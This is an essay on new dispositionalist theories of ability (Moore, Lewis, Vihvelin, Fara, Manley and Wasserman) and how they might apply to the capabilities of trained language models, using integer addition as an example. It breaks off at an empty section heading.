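# New dispositionalism about abilities and its application to trained neural networks

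## Abilities, dispositions and the "would if she tried" analysis

New dispositionalism is a group of philosophical theories that hold that an ability, such as the ability to speak French, is a disposition or a bundle of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain trigger. For example, salt tends to dissolve in water, and a fragile glass tends to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) lists Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara as defenders of the view, in work published from 2003 onwards, and takes the label from Randolph Clarke, one of their critics. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) state the general thesis that an agent is able to do something if and only if she has a disposition to do it when she tries, or when she has some other suitable motivation.

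Comparing abilities to dispositions is attractive because both persist while idle. A glass is fragile in the cupboard, and a French speaker can speak French while she is silent. But some dispositions, such as fragility or a person's tendency to lose her temper, are not abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action. Speaking French is therefore an ability, while understanding it is another sort of power, because understanding is not normally something one does. On this usage, a glass has no abilities. Whether a computer program has any depends on whether it is an agent and whether its outputs are actions, and the entry acknowledges that both notions are contentious and have vague borders.

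People who build and test artificial intelligence (AI) make similar claims about their models, such as that a model can add, translate or write working code. They usually call these abilities capabilities. Like the claim that someone can speak French, a capability claim covers more than what the system is doing at the moment. If a human ability is a disposition that rests on the agent's own make-up, a capability might similarly rest on a trained network's weights. Whether the theory applies to networks depends on how it works for people and how much of it requires an agent who tries.

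### Moore's analysis

The theory descends from an analysis of ability proposed in the dispute over free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, and a woman stayed at home yesterday, earlier events had settled that she would, and it is hard to see how she could have gone out. Compatibilists hold that free will is possible even if determinism is true. In 1912, G. E. Moore offered them a way to say that she could have gone out. He observed that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five, although he did neither. The difference, he suggested, is that he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to. On the analysis now named after him, S is able to do A if and only if S would do A if she tried to do A. (Some versions have "chose", "decided" or "intended"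 in place of "tried".) Whittle (2010) explains on the compatibilists' behalf, in *Dispositional Abilities*, that determinism does not threaten this sort of ability, because the test concerns possible situations in which the agent chooses differently. Moore was more cautious than the tradition he started. He made several suggestions without separating them clearly, and he remained unsure whether this was the "could" that free will requires.

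### The golfer and the bowl of sweets

On the "would if she tried" analysis, everyone who has an ability would succeed if she tried, and everyone who would succeed if she tried has the ability. Philosophers have found a counterexample to each claim.

In an example from J. L. Austin, a good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, since she did try, but one miss hardly shows that she is unable to sink such putts. Vetter's version in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* adds a gust of wind that carries the ball off, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a plain miss. A defender of Moore can reply, with some force, that his analysis concerns the ability to sink this putt on this occasion, which the golfer did lack, and not her general competence. But then the analysis no longer covers what most people mean when they say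 that somebody can play golf.

Keith Lehrer objected that the conditional can be true of someone who lacks the ability. He imagined a man who is offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. The man has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, since nothing is wrong with his arm, but the aversion prevents him from choosing it. Lehrer concluded that he is utterly unable to touch one. Later writers often replace him with a patient in a coma, who would walk if she chose to but cannot choose anything. Whittle says that such an ability to walk "seems hollow".

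Lehrer's case damaged the analysis more than Austin's did, because limiting the analysis to particular occasions does not answer it. Lehrer's case, along with new arguments that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise, led many compatibilists to abandon Moore's approach and look for a kind of moral responsibility that does not require that ability. Yet for most people and most actions, what someone is able to do closely matches what she would do if she tried. This match still needed explaining, since an analysis that is simply mistaken should not come so close to being right.

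### Why the same analysis fails for a glass

The new dispositionalists found their explanation in a separate debate about ordinary physical dispositions. Three terms from that debate recur throughout. When a blow breaks a fragile glass, the blow is the *stimulus* and the breaking is the *manifestation*. The same blow would leave a steel cup whole, so some property of the glass, presumably something about its molecular structure, must help cause the breaking. That property is the *basis* of the glass's fragility. Different fragile things may have different bases.

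Fragility is easy to analyze in Moore's style. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) calls this the simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a certain stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent that stimulus. He thought that everybody used to believe this analysis, but that it was false.

A crystal glass packed tightly in styrofoam is still fragile, although a blow would not break it. The packing is a *mask*, meaning that it blocks the disposition's manifestation (here, breaking) but leaves the disposition and its basis in place. So a thing can have a disposition even when the corresponding "would if" statement is false.

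C. B. Martin described a dead wire connected to a machine, the electro-fink. Because the wire is dead, it has no disposition to pass current to a conductor that touches it. But the machine detects any such contact and immediately makes the wire live, so current would flow if a conductor touched it. The "would if" statement is therefore true, even though the wire lacks the disposition until it is touched. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead when touched. In that case, the untouched wire has the disposition, but the "would if" statement is false. A *fink* is anything that, like Martin's machine, makes a thing gain or lose a disposition when the stimulus occurs.

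These devices can seem contrived because they appear to act instantly. If the reversed machine takes even a moment, some current will flow first, and the simple analysis will have been right after all. Lewis avoids this problem by defining the response as a current strong and long enough to electrocute someone. A machine that cuts the current part-way through prevents that response without having to act instantly, and such a machine is just a fast, sensitive circuit-breaker.

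A more stubborn critic may say that a live wire on a circuit-breaker is not disposed to electrocute anyone, because its overall tendency is to cut out. Lewis answers with the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a particular glass. The sorcerer has done nothing to the glass, but he watches it and is resolved to cast a protective spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass would therefore not break if struck, but its own properties are exactly the same as those of the other, fragile glasses from its production line. Lewis concludes that it is as fragile as they are, and that the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer.

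The argument assumes that two things with the same intrinsic properties (those a thing has in itself, apart from its surroundings) have the same dispositions if they are subject to the same laws of nature. Lewis does not prove this premise. He finds both it and the simple conditional analysis attractive, but they conflict, and he judges the analysis to be the less attractive of the two. In support he offers a less magical case, in which a weak and peaceable man named Willie has a very big brother who is not at all peaceable. Anyone who bothers Willie will come to harm, yet few people would call this danger a disposition of Willie's. The basis of the danger is in the brother, and for Lewis only a thing's own intrinsic properties can be the basis of its dispositions.

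Masks are more controversial than finks. Wood that someone heats in a vacuum chamber does not burn, and one can describe this as a masked disposition to burn. One can also say that the stimulus was wrong from the start, and that wood is disposed to burn when someone heats it in air. Lewis leaned towards the more careful description. A poison, he thought, is really a substance disposed to kill when somebody swallows it without the antidote, and he suspected that the two descriptions might differ only in book-keeping. (His own repaired analysis, which supposes that the basis stays in place while the stimulus does its work, avoids the problem of finks and, as Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, argues, fails to solve the problem of masks.)

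Whittle doubts that more careful descriptions can capture an ordinary notion such as fragility. A sturdy brick may have one weak spot where an ordinary blow would shatter it, but that doesn't make the brick fragile. She proposes that people ascribe dispositions at two levels. A thing is globally fragile if it would break in a suitable range of cases, and it has a local disposition to break if it would break in one exactly specified set of circumstances. A glass in packing is globally fragile but lacks the local disposition to break-when-struck-in-this-packing. She treats abilities in the same way. Sally, who freezes whenever her aunt is in the room, can sing but cannot sing-with-her-aunt-present. This seems right, and it means that anyone who ascribes a disposition or an ability needs to give some account of which circumstances count.

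### What the new dispositionalists concluded

Vetter compares Austin's golfer, at least in the windy version, to the glass in its packing, and the coma patient to Martin's dead wire. The golfer has the ability, but something external blocks its exercise. The patient has no ability to move her arm now, but she would have acquired one in any situation in which she tried to move it.

On this view, Moore's analysis failed because "would if" statements are an unreliable guide to dispositions of every kind, so its failure is no evidence against his underlying thought that an ability is a matter of how action depends on the will. This also explains why the analysis nearly succeeds. Most fragile things break when struck, so the simple conditional analysis is a good rule of thumb for glasses, and Moore's is a good rule of thumb for people for the same reason. The remedy is to replace the "would if"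 statement with a disposition: S is able to do A if and only if S has the disposition to do A when she tries to do A. Any theory that correctly handles the packed glass and the dead wire should then handle the golfer and the patient as well.

The parallel gives us reason to reopen Moore's project, but not yet to think that it succeeds. Neither pairing is perfect. When a golfer misses on a windless day, nothing like packing or a gust interferes, so her case calls for dispositions that sometimes fail to manifest even without interference. The patient's case differs from the wire's in the order of events, since she would have to wake before she could try, whereas the wire goes live after the conductor touches it. Vetter and Jaster argue that the new theory inherits some of the old one's problems and has others of its own.

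### A pianist without a piano

A concert pianist on a train has the training, memory and hands to play the piano, but there is no piano on the train. In Vihvelin's terms, she has the narrow ability to play but not the wide ability. A *narrow ability* is the skill and the physical and mental make-up that an act requires, whatever the present surroundings. A *wide ability* is a narrow ability together with the means and opportunity to use it now. An exact physical double of the pianist sitting at a keyboard would have the same narrow abilities as her, just as the sorcerer's glass is as fragile as its siblings, but only the double would have the wide ability to play.

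Many philosophers draw a similar distinction between general and specific abilities, which is easy to confuse with this one. A tennis player far from any court has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific one, much like the pianist. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vihvelin allows that someone may lack a narrow ability at one time and keep the general ability, because she has the narrow one at most other times. For example, the present make-up of a pianist under general anaesthetic does not let her play, but it would be odd to say that she is no longer someone who can play the piano.

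### Language models and the addition of integers

The AI systems to which people now ascribe capabilities are mostly built around large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. Such a network is a long sequence of arithmetical operations on lists of numbers. Its *architecture* specifies the operations and their order. Its *weights* are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how strongly each intermediate result affects the next. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, and the network uses the same ones for every question from every user.

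Input and output text is divided into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. The input text is the *prompt*. The network uses the prompt to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate step, *sampling*, then picks one token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random so that more probable tokens are picked more often. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

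Take the prompt "58 + 67 =". A child who adds in columns starts on the right: 8 and 7 make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1; then 5, 6 and the carried 1 make 12, and the answer is 125. A model that produces the answer one digit at a time has to start on the left. Unless it first writes out some working, the carry must already have had its effect when the network computes the probabilities for the middle digit, which is 2 with the carry and 1 without it. (Some models treat 125 as a single token, and then the whole sum has to be finished at once.)

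Suppose a network of this second kind gives the token "125" a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest among wrong answers. If the sampling method always picks the most likely token, the model is right every time. If it samples at random according to these probabilities, the model is wrong about one time in ten. The weights and the prompt are the same in both cases.

Fine-tuning and the software around the model can also change the result. *Fine-tuning* is additional training after a network's main training, usually on a smaller and more selective set of examples, and it alters the weights. Developers use it to turn a network that merely continues text into an assistant that answers questions, or one that declines certain requests. The software around the model leaves the weights alone, but it may add instructions to the prompt, filter the output, or connect the model to tools. If the model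 requests a calculator, the software can run it and insert the result into the text. The user sees a correct sum whether the model or the calculator did the addition. A model that cannot add but has a calculator is in something like Willie's position.

The running example is adding two integers, because the right answers are undisputed and a simple program can mark any number of them. There are 10^20 ordered pairs of whole numbers with up to ten digits each, so no test can cover them all, and the claim that a model can add always goes beyond the sums it has done. One answer proves little either way, since a guess at the last digit is right one time in ten and an error may be like the golfer's missed putt. The same is true of a schoolchild, but she can try to get the sum right, and her trying is the stimulus in the new dispositionalists' account of her abilities. A network has a prompt, its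 weights and a sampling step, and it is not obvious which of these, if any, could take the place of trying.

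## Vihvelin: an ability is a bundle of dispositions with an intrinsic basis

Kadri Vihvelin builds her theory of ability on David Lewis's repaired analysis of dispositions, so what she can claim about people depends on how his repair works. According to Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions*, a thing x is disposed at a time t to respond to stimulus S with response R if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B that meets this condition. If S happened to x at t, and x kept B for long enough, then S and B would together cause x to give R, and B would be everything that x itself contributed to the cause.

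### Martin's wire, clause by clause

Lewis reached this wording after several failed drafts, which he tested on examples involving glasses. Martin's wire example shows the purpose of each clause just as well. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek uses Lewis's format to say that, at noon, the wire is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it.

Take first the live wire that the machine makes go dead at a touch. B is whatever state of the wire makes it live. Lewis's test adds to the touch the supposition that the wire keeps B anyway, and in that case current would flow. So the wire has the disposition, as it should. The test relies on two statements that are true together:

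- If a conductor touched the wire, the wire would not stay live.
- If a conductor touched the wire and the wire stayed live, current would flow.

They do not contradict each other, because the second describes a possibility further from the actual situation than the first does. The simpler supposition, that the wire keeps all its intrinsic properties when the conductor touches it, would not work, because carrying a current is itself a change in the wire. Lewis makes the same point about a glass, which would not break if someone struck it without deforming it or making it vibrate.

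The other clauses matter when the wire is dead and the machine would make it live if someone touched it. Current would then flow, so the analysis has to rule out every property of the dead wire that might be mistaken for B. One candidate is being attached to such a machine. The wire would keep that property when touched, and the property would help to cause the current, but it is not intrinsic, just as Willie's having a big brother is not. Another candidate is the wire's reddish colour, which is intrinsic and would also survive the touch. But the colour does not help to cause the current, and Lewis requires that B and the stimulus cause the response.

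The unbroken copper is the hardest candidate to exclude. It is intrinsic, the wire would keep it, and it would be among the causes of the current. But the wire also needs to be live, and the machine makes it live only after the touch. Lewis therefore requires an "x-complete cause", which includes every intrinsic property of x that contributes to the response but may leave out events elsewhere. The copper alone is not x-complete, so the dead wire lacks the disposition.

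All this treats being live as a state of the wire itself. An electrician might object that being live means being connected to a power supply, in which case Lewis would have to say that the disposition belongs to the circuit. He accepted the risk of such surprises, writing that if negative charge turned out to involve a surrounding aether, electrons would not be disposed to repel one another after all. He preferred that risk to attributing his brother's dangerousness to Willie.

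Lewis's analysis settles when a thing has a disposition but leaves open what the disposition is. One could identify a glass's fragility with B itself, or with the more abstract property of having some such B, which glasses and biscuits might share although their structures differ. Lewis preferred the second answer but designed his analysis to be compatible with either. Clarke notes in *Free Will and Abilities to Act* that Vihvelin's account leaves the same choice open. So someone who thinks of a trained network's weights as B need not identify them with the network's capability.

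### A pianist who is not playing

In *Free Will Demystified* (2004), Vihvelin replaces the stimulus in Lewis's analysis of dispositions with the agent's will. On her analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if she has an intrinsic property or set of properties, B, such that if she chose to do it and kept B for long enough, her choice and B would together cause her to do it. B must be everything she contributes besides the choice. "Decided", "intended" or "tried" may replace "chose". Vetter points out that the formula looks more complicated than Michael Fara's only because it spells out Lewis's analysis where Fara uses the word "disposition".

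A pianist is reading a newspaper next to her piano. B consists of her trained brain and nerves and her working hands. If she chose to play and kept B through the first few bars, her choice and B would together cause her to play. So even while she is reading, she has the ability to play. Moore's simpler analysis has the same result.

The two analyses give different results if a jealous rival is watching her, resolved to paralyse her hands the moment she chooses to play. It is then false that she would play if she chose to, but she still has B, so on Vihvelin's analysis she is as able to play as she was before the rival arrived. In the opposite case, a neurosurgeon stands ready to give a complete novice the right nerve connections as soon as he chooses to play. The novice would play if he chose to, but he doesn't yet have B, so he lacks the ability. The two cases parallel those of the live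 wire and the dead wire, and Vihvelin's results seem right for narrow abilities.

The pianist on a train is a harder case for the 2004 analysis. She still has B, but without a piano, her choice and B would not cause her to play. Taken literally, the analysis implies that she loses her ability when she boards the train. Since a narrow ability should be the same in any surroundings, the analysis needs some way to include a piano in the counterfactual situation.

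### What is in the bundle

Vetter notes that Vihvelin offered the 2004 formula only for simple abilities. Vihvelin thinks the ability to make choices on the basis of reasons is what matters to free will, and she takes this ability to be a bundle of simpler dispositions. The encyclopedia article *Kadri Vihvelin* mentions a disposition to form and revise beliefs in response to evidence and argument, and another to form intentions in response to desires. Vihvelin's 2013 book, which Clarke quotes, has a longer list that includes thinking of alternative courses of action, weighing ends, planning, criticizing one's past conduct and resolving to behave differently.

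No single disposition on this list would be enough. A woman deciding whether to go out, for example, might hear that a storm is coming. If she could form intentions but could not revise her beliefs, the forecast would make no difference to her decision. If she could revise her beliefs but her desires never led to an intention, she would understand the danger but not decide what to do. And if it never occurred to her that she might stay in, she would have nothing to compare with going out. "Bundle" is a rather loose word for these dispositions, because they also have to work together. The belief that the forecast produces must be available when she forms her intention.

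Clarke would add dispositions to treat certain facts as reasons and to be motivated by them. A person who is never motivated to do something, however good the reason, is a poor example of someone free to do it. Vihvelin could presumably accept this addition. As Vetter observes, however, Vihvelin gives no general account of the abilities that free will requires. This is a larger gap, because it leaves the bundle as a list of examples.

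The bundle may also be the wrong ability to discuss. Vihvelin compares the ability to choose for reasons to malleability. A malleable strip can bend either way, and a person can exercise the same ability by choosing to go out or by choosing to stay in. Clarke replies that the dispute about determinism usually concerns something more specific, such as whether a woman who chose to stay in was able to choose to go out. This is a fair point, since Lehrer's man, who could not choose the red sweets, may have been capable of choosing for reasons in general.

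### The 2013 version

In *Causes, Laws, and Free Will* (2013), Vihvelin still holds that the narrow abilities we need for free will are intrinsic dispositions or bundles of them. But she now applies the formula only to a "highly interesting subset" of narrow abilities, those that have trying as their stimulus, and drops choosing, deciding and intending as alternative stimuli.

She also changes the conditional. A person has a narrow ability if she has an intrinsic property B such that, in a suitable proportion of test cases in which she tries and keeps B, her trying and B would cause her to succeed. As before, B must be all that she contributes. Vihvelin takes the idea of a proportion from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, and it allows for a good golfer's occasional miss. A test case is a situation suited to finding out whether someone has the ability. For riding a bicycle, it includes a bicycle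 and somewhere to ride it, and it excludes bullies waiting to knock the rider off. For the pianist it presumably includes a piano, so she can keep her narrow ability on the train, where she has no piano.

Vihvelin needs a definition of trying on which it can cause action, because trying is the stimulus, the action is its manifestation, and a stimulus has to cause its manifestation. On one well-known view, raising an arm is performing a mental act of trying that makes the arm go up, so the trying is part of the raising. On another, a successful attempt to raise an arm is the raising itself. Neither view allows the trying to cause the raising. Vihvelin therefore counts an intention or desire to do something here and now as trying, provided that it causes at least the beginning of what the person believes will bring her closer to doing it. For example, if the pianist's desire to play makes her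 hand start moving towards the lid, that desire is her trying to play.

On Vihvelin's definition, two exactly similar desires may differ in whether they are tryings, because only one of them has the required effect. Clarke accepts this as a technical use of "trying", but he wonders why an intention or desire could not be the stimulus by itself. The power to get from an intention to a first movement is surely part of being able to act. Vihvelin's definition includes that power in the stimulus, so the formula no longer tests for it. A person whose intentions never produced any movement would never count as trying, and so never as trying and failing.

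### An egg that bounces and an arm that does not rise

Clarke's first doubt about the new formula is that it seems circular, because a test case must be free of masks, and one needs to know what the ability is to tell what would mask it. He allows that Vihvelin might be content with a true equivalence that does not reduce abilities to anything simpler. In *Abilities to do otherwise*, Kittle argues that defining an ability always requires a stimulus, a manifestation and a set of circumstances in which to expect that manifestation, and that this undermines the 2013 account. Test cases do include circumstances, but Vihvelin has no independent way to say which ones. Proportions also raise a technical problem, since the successes and the failures may both be infinite in number.

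The formula gives the wrong answer in two more damaging cases. In the first, a soft-boiled egg splatters when dropped. But if the egg kept its shape when it hit the floor, its mass and shape would make it bounce. Its mass and shape can therefore serve as B, and the formula implies that the egg has a disposition to bounce. (Clarke takes this example from Stephen Yablo.) The clause about test cases does not help, because nothing outside the egg is interfering with it.

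In the second case, a bundle of nerves between Sam's brain and his shoulder is loose. It is still connected, but it would disconnect if he tried to raise his right arm, and the arm would not move. Sam has normal strength and, for now, connected nerves. If he tried to raise the arm and kept those properties, it would go up, so the formula implies that he has the narrow ability to raise it. Clarke finds this implication unwelcome, and it is hard to disagree, since a doctor who knew about the loose nerves would hardly tell Sam that he could raise his arm.

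The trouble comes from supposing that B stays in place. Lewis introduced this supposition so that a glass would not lose its fragility merely because a sorcerer was watching. But it also keeps B in place when the threat is one of the thing's own defects, and such a defect is what stops Sam. A defender might limit the supposition to threats from outside. That would give the right answer for Sam, but it would conflict with Lewis's view that a thing could be disposed to break when struck and also, because of another of its own properties, disposed to lose its fragility when struck.

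Clarke suggests that Vihvelin could drop both the test cases and what she borrows from Lewis, and rely on the proportion. Among all the possible occasions on which someone strikes a fragile glass, very few involve sorcerers or packing, so exceptional cases will seldom affect the result. This version handles the egg and Sam correctly, because dropped eggs nearly always splatter and Sam would nearly always fail. As Clarke acknowledges, it has trouble with Mark Johnston's imagined chameleon, which is green but blushes red whenever anyone is about to look at it. Johnston thinks the chameleon is disposed to look green to an observer, although it almost never would. In both Sam and the chameleon, something internal removes the basis as soon as the stimulus occurs or is about to occur. Yet we are inclined to say that Sam lacks the ability and, if Johnston is right, that the chameleon has the disposition.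 A single formula may not fit both judgments.

Vihvelin has a general answer to difficulties of this kind. According to Franklin's review of *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, she holds that the defence of her main theses does not depend on her particular analysis of dispositions. That seems right as far as it goes, since philosophers have no agreed analysis of fragility either, and they do not conclude that glasses are not fragile. Her argument about determinism needs the claim that narrow abilities are dispositions, whatever the correct analysis of dispositions is.

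### The argument that determinism leaves abilities intact

Vihvelin's argument concerns free will, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, her own entry, separates from the question of moral responsibility. Suppose that determinism is true and that a woman stayed at home yesterday. The door was unlocked, and she was awake and in good health. The argument that she was nevertheless able to go out runs roughly as follows:

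1. A narrow ability is an intrinsic disposition or a bundle of them.
2. Things can have dispositions that they are not manifesting, even if determinism is true. An unstruck match in a deterministic world is still disposed to light.
3. So, even if determinism is true, people can have narrow abilities that they are not exercising.
4. A person with a narrow ability also has the wide ability if she has the means and opportunity and there is no obstacle. An obstacle is something that would have made her fail if she had tried while it was present.
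5. Determinism does not take away anyone's means or opportunity, and it does not imply that people who did not try would have failed if they had.
6. So, even if determinism is true, people can have wide abilities that they are not exercising.
7. To have free will is to have the right bundle of dispositions in surroundings that allow one to exercise them.
8. So determinism gives us no reason to think that we lack free will.

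The fifth premise is less obvious than it looks. If determinism is true, the woman could have tried to go out only if the past or the laws of nature had been at least slightly different. But it does not follow that the door would then have jammed. If she had tried, she would very probably have reached the street.

Clarke agrees that determinism does not take away people's skills, break their bones or hide their guitars, and he thinks its opponents would be unwise to say that it does. His doubts about the first premise concern how far the comparison with fragility extends. A fragile thing may crack, shatter or crumble when someone strikes, squeezes or shakes it, so no single pair of stimulus and response seems to capture fragility. Clarke recognizes that this may be less of a problem for abilities, since the manifestation of an ability such as the ability to drive to the supermarket and buy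 milk is already specified.

Finding a stimulus is harder when the act is a decision. A person sometimes tries to make up her mind, and her decision might then be a response to that effort. But people do not ordinarily decide to go out because they first intended to decide to go out. So the formula that has trying as its stimulus omits an ability that most people would regard as central to free will. Vihvelin's book gives a partial reply, which is that she never claimed that every ability to act has trying as its stimulus. This avoids the counterexample but leaves open what the stimulus for deciding is.

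Franklin finds the weak point in the definition of an obstacle, which he illustrates with a kind of intervener that Vihvelin calls a Preemptor. Suppose that somebody wants the woman to stay at home and can recognize an early sign, such as a passing thought, that she will choose to go out unless he intervenes. He would step in at that sign, before she could begin to try. Yesterday the sign never appeared and he did nothing. By Vihvelin's definition he was not an obstacle, because there is no possible situation in which she tries to go out while he is on guard and he makes her fail. Vihvelin accepts this result and concludes that the woman had both the narrow and the wide ability to go out.

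Franklin asks why something that would make an attempt fail should count as an obstacle when something that makes the attempt impossible does not, and he finds no defence of this distinction in the book. The distinction matters for the main argument because people who think that determinism threatens free will usually fear that, given the past and the laws, no attempt other than the actual one was possible, not that their attempts would fail. A definition that counts only what would make an attempt fail does not answer that fear. Vihvelin is still right that the woman's make-up and surroundings were suitable for going out, and this is worth knowing, but her opponents have no reason to accept the fourth premise as she states it.

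Clarke's main objection is to the seventh premise. Someone deliberating about whether to go out assumes that the decision is up to her, and Vihvelin sometimes describes free will in these terms. But whether a vase breaks depends on the blow and on how fragile the vase is, and is not up to the vase. If human abilities have the same structure, whether a person exercises one seems to depend just as completely on whether the right stimulus has occurred.

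Vihvelin replies that we have control over what we do because our dispositions, unlike a vase's, belong to creatures with minds, who can direct their thoughts and movements towards goals. The stimulus is a person's own intention, and deliberation and self-criticism can shape which intentions she forms. Clarke grants that these differences are important. But each extra disposition needs its own stimulus, and he does not see how adding more dispositions makes the outcome up to anyone. The difficulty would remain if determinism were false, because a vase that broke partly by chance would have no more control over breaking than one that was determined to break. So even if Clarke's objection succeeds, it does not support the view that free will requires an undetermined world.

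## Fara: ability claims that allow exceptions

Michael Fara gives up the "would if" statement that Vihvelin tries to repair. Fara (2005), in *Dispositions and habituals*, starts by observing that dispositions often fail to manifest even when the right trigger occurs. Pastries are disposed to go bad when left lying around, but lacquered pastries in a baker's window don't go bad. He thinks any account of dispositions should be compatible with such ordinary facts.

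His analysis relies on sentences that linguists call *habituals*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example "John walks to school", which is true even if John occasionally drives, whereas "John always walks to school" would be false if he drove once. A habitual can also be true when the event it describes has never happened. One of Fara's examples is "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica", which could be true because that is Mary's job, even if her office has never received any.

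On Fara's analysis, a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it Ms when C. A glass is fragile if something about the glass itself, such as its molecular structure, makes it true that it breaks when struck. The property must be intrinsic to exclude cases like Lewis's example of Willie, where the habitual "People who bother Willie come to harm" is true because of Willie's brother.

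Fara holds that a habitual is true if and only if every exception to it is permissible, according to *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions* (Yli-Vakkuri 2010). An exception to "this glass breaks when struck" is a case in which someone strikes the glass and it does not break. If the glass was in styrofoam, the exception is permissible, so the habitual is still true and the glass is still fragile. Fara's analysis therefore needs no special clause for masks, because habituals already allow exceptions.

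If the stimulus condition never actually occurs, Fara considers the situations in which it does occur that are closest to the actual one. Otherwise, a toaster oven that nobody ever switches on would count as crushing oranges when switched on, because there would be no exceptions. In the closest situations in which someone switches it on, the oven crushes no oranges and nothing excuses the failure, so the habitual is false. Similarly, a network that nobody has run does not count as adding correctly just because it has never given a wrong answer.

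### Trying in particular circumstances

In 2008, Fara analysed abilities in terms of dispositions. In the formulation that Vetter quotes, someone has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if she is disposed to do A when, in C, she tries to. Fara limits the analysis to voluntary actions, those that a person can in principle try to perform.

If we read "disposed" as Fara's earlier paper does, an ability claim becomes a habitual about trying. Austin's golfer is able to sink short putts because something in her training and physique makes it true that she sinks them when she tries. A miss in a gust of wind is a permissible exception. A miss on a windless day, which no mask explains, can also be one if permissible exceptions include ordinary slips.

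Whether someone has an ability also depends on what "in circumstances C" covers. Whittle's Sally can sing in most circumstances, but not in front of her aunt. If C is an ordinary round of golf, a miss caused by a sudden gust is an exception, but if C is a gale, the wind is one of the specified circumstances, and a golfer who keeps missing lacks the ability to sink putts in them. Someone who leaves C unstated can always decide afterwards which circumstances she meant.

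Fara treats things that prevent the stimulus differently from masks. Vetter and Jaster quote his example of a rubber ball nailed to a wall. Nobody can drop the ball, so according to Fara it has no dispositions about what happens when it is dropped, and is no more disposed to bounce than to melt. The packed glass is different because someone can still strike it. Fara applies his point about the ball to explain why a patient in a coma, who cannot try to raise her arm, is unable to raise it.

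The principle is hard to accept. Clarke objects that it would make the solubility of salt depend on whether the salt was in an unbreakable container. The principle also goes beyond what Fara says about habituals. In the closest situation in which someone drops the ball, she has first pulled out the nail, and the ball bounces. So "this ball bounces when dropped" should be true by the rule used for the toaster oven. Applied to a language model, the principle would imply that a developer could remove all the model's capabilities by locking away the only copy of its weights so that nobody could run it, and restore them by unlocking the weights. It seems more natural to say that the locked-away model has capabilities that nobody can use.

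### Weak spots and strong spots

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, keep "would if" statements but use a great many of them instead of one. They were responding to philosophers who deal with masks by specifying the stimulus more precisely. On that approach, calling something fragile might mean that it would break if dropped on Earth from exactly one metre, through air of a given density, onto a surface of a given hardness.

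Manley and Wasserman object that any one precise test can give the wrong result. Their sturdy concrete block, like Whittle's brick, has one weak spot, a corner on which it would break if it landed at just the right angle and with just the right force. If the precise definition of fragility specified that drop, the block would meet the definition without being fragile, so passing one precise test is not enough for fragility. A fragile crystal glass may also have a strong spot and survive one exact kind of drop, so an object can be fragile without passing every such test.

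They propose that a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a specific way for the stimulus to occur, including everything causally relevant to the response. The block breaks in very few dropping cases, while the glass breaks in most of them. The proposal also explains comparisons, since one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of cases. A single "would if" statement does not allow for such degrees because it is either true or false.

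The required proportion depends on the context and need not be high. Whittle applies the idea to abilities, observing that the standard for being able to run fast is different in a playground than at the Olympics. In Manley and Wasserman's example, a man named Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening although he would do so on only about a third of evenings. But Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable for. If the only answer is that it must be whatever makes the disposition claim correct, the analysis explains little.

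### A thousand sums

The claim "this model adds four-digit numbers" covers 81 million ordered pairs, since there are 9,000 four-digit numbers. Suppose someone tests two models on the same 1,000 pairs, and each gets 970 right and 30 wrong.

One model's errors are scattered. Its software samples tokens at random, and for every sum the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97. If the tester repeats the test, the model will again get about 30 sums wrong, but on average only about one of them will be a sum it got wrong before.

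The other model's errors all involve repeated carrying. In 4,768 + 7,546 = 12,314, for instance, every column produces a carry. Suppose the test happened to contain 30 such sums, and the model always gets them wrong and everything else right.

The claim seems true of the model with scattered errors, as it is of a competent clerk who occasionally slips. It seems false of the other model, because carrying is part of addition. If a pupil went wrong whenever every column carried, a teacher would say that the pupil had not finished learning to add. A narrower claim is true of this model, namely that it adds four-digit numbers unless every column carries.

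Fara's account can give both of these verdicts. The scattered errors are good candidates for permissible exceptions, because the weights strongly favour the right answer to every sum and the errors come only from random sampling. The carrying errors, by contrast, come from the network itself and affect a whole class of sums that the ability claim was meant to cover. But this reasoning relies on an understanding of what addition involves, which the rule that every exception must be permissible does not provide.

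The proportion account has more trouble, because both models succeed 97% of the time. If a suitable proportion is 95%, both models can add, and if it is 99%, neither can. The success rate also depends on which sums are in the test. Every column carries in 30 out of 1,000 sums in the test, but in about 89 out of 1,000 among all 81 million pairs. On a random sample, the model that cannot handle repeated carrying would score about 91%, while the other would still score about 97%. There are finitely many four-digit sums, so the problem of comparing infinite sets does not arise. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Manley and Wasserman also need some way to weigh different cases, and here that choice changes one model's score by six percentage points.

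### One number or two

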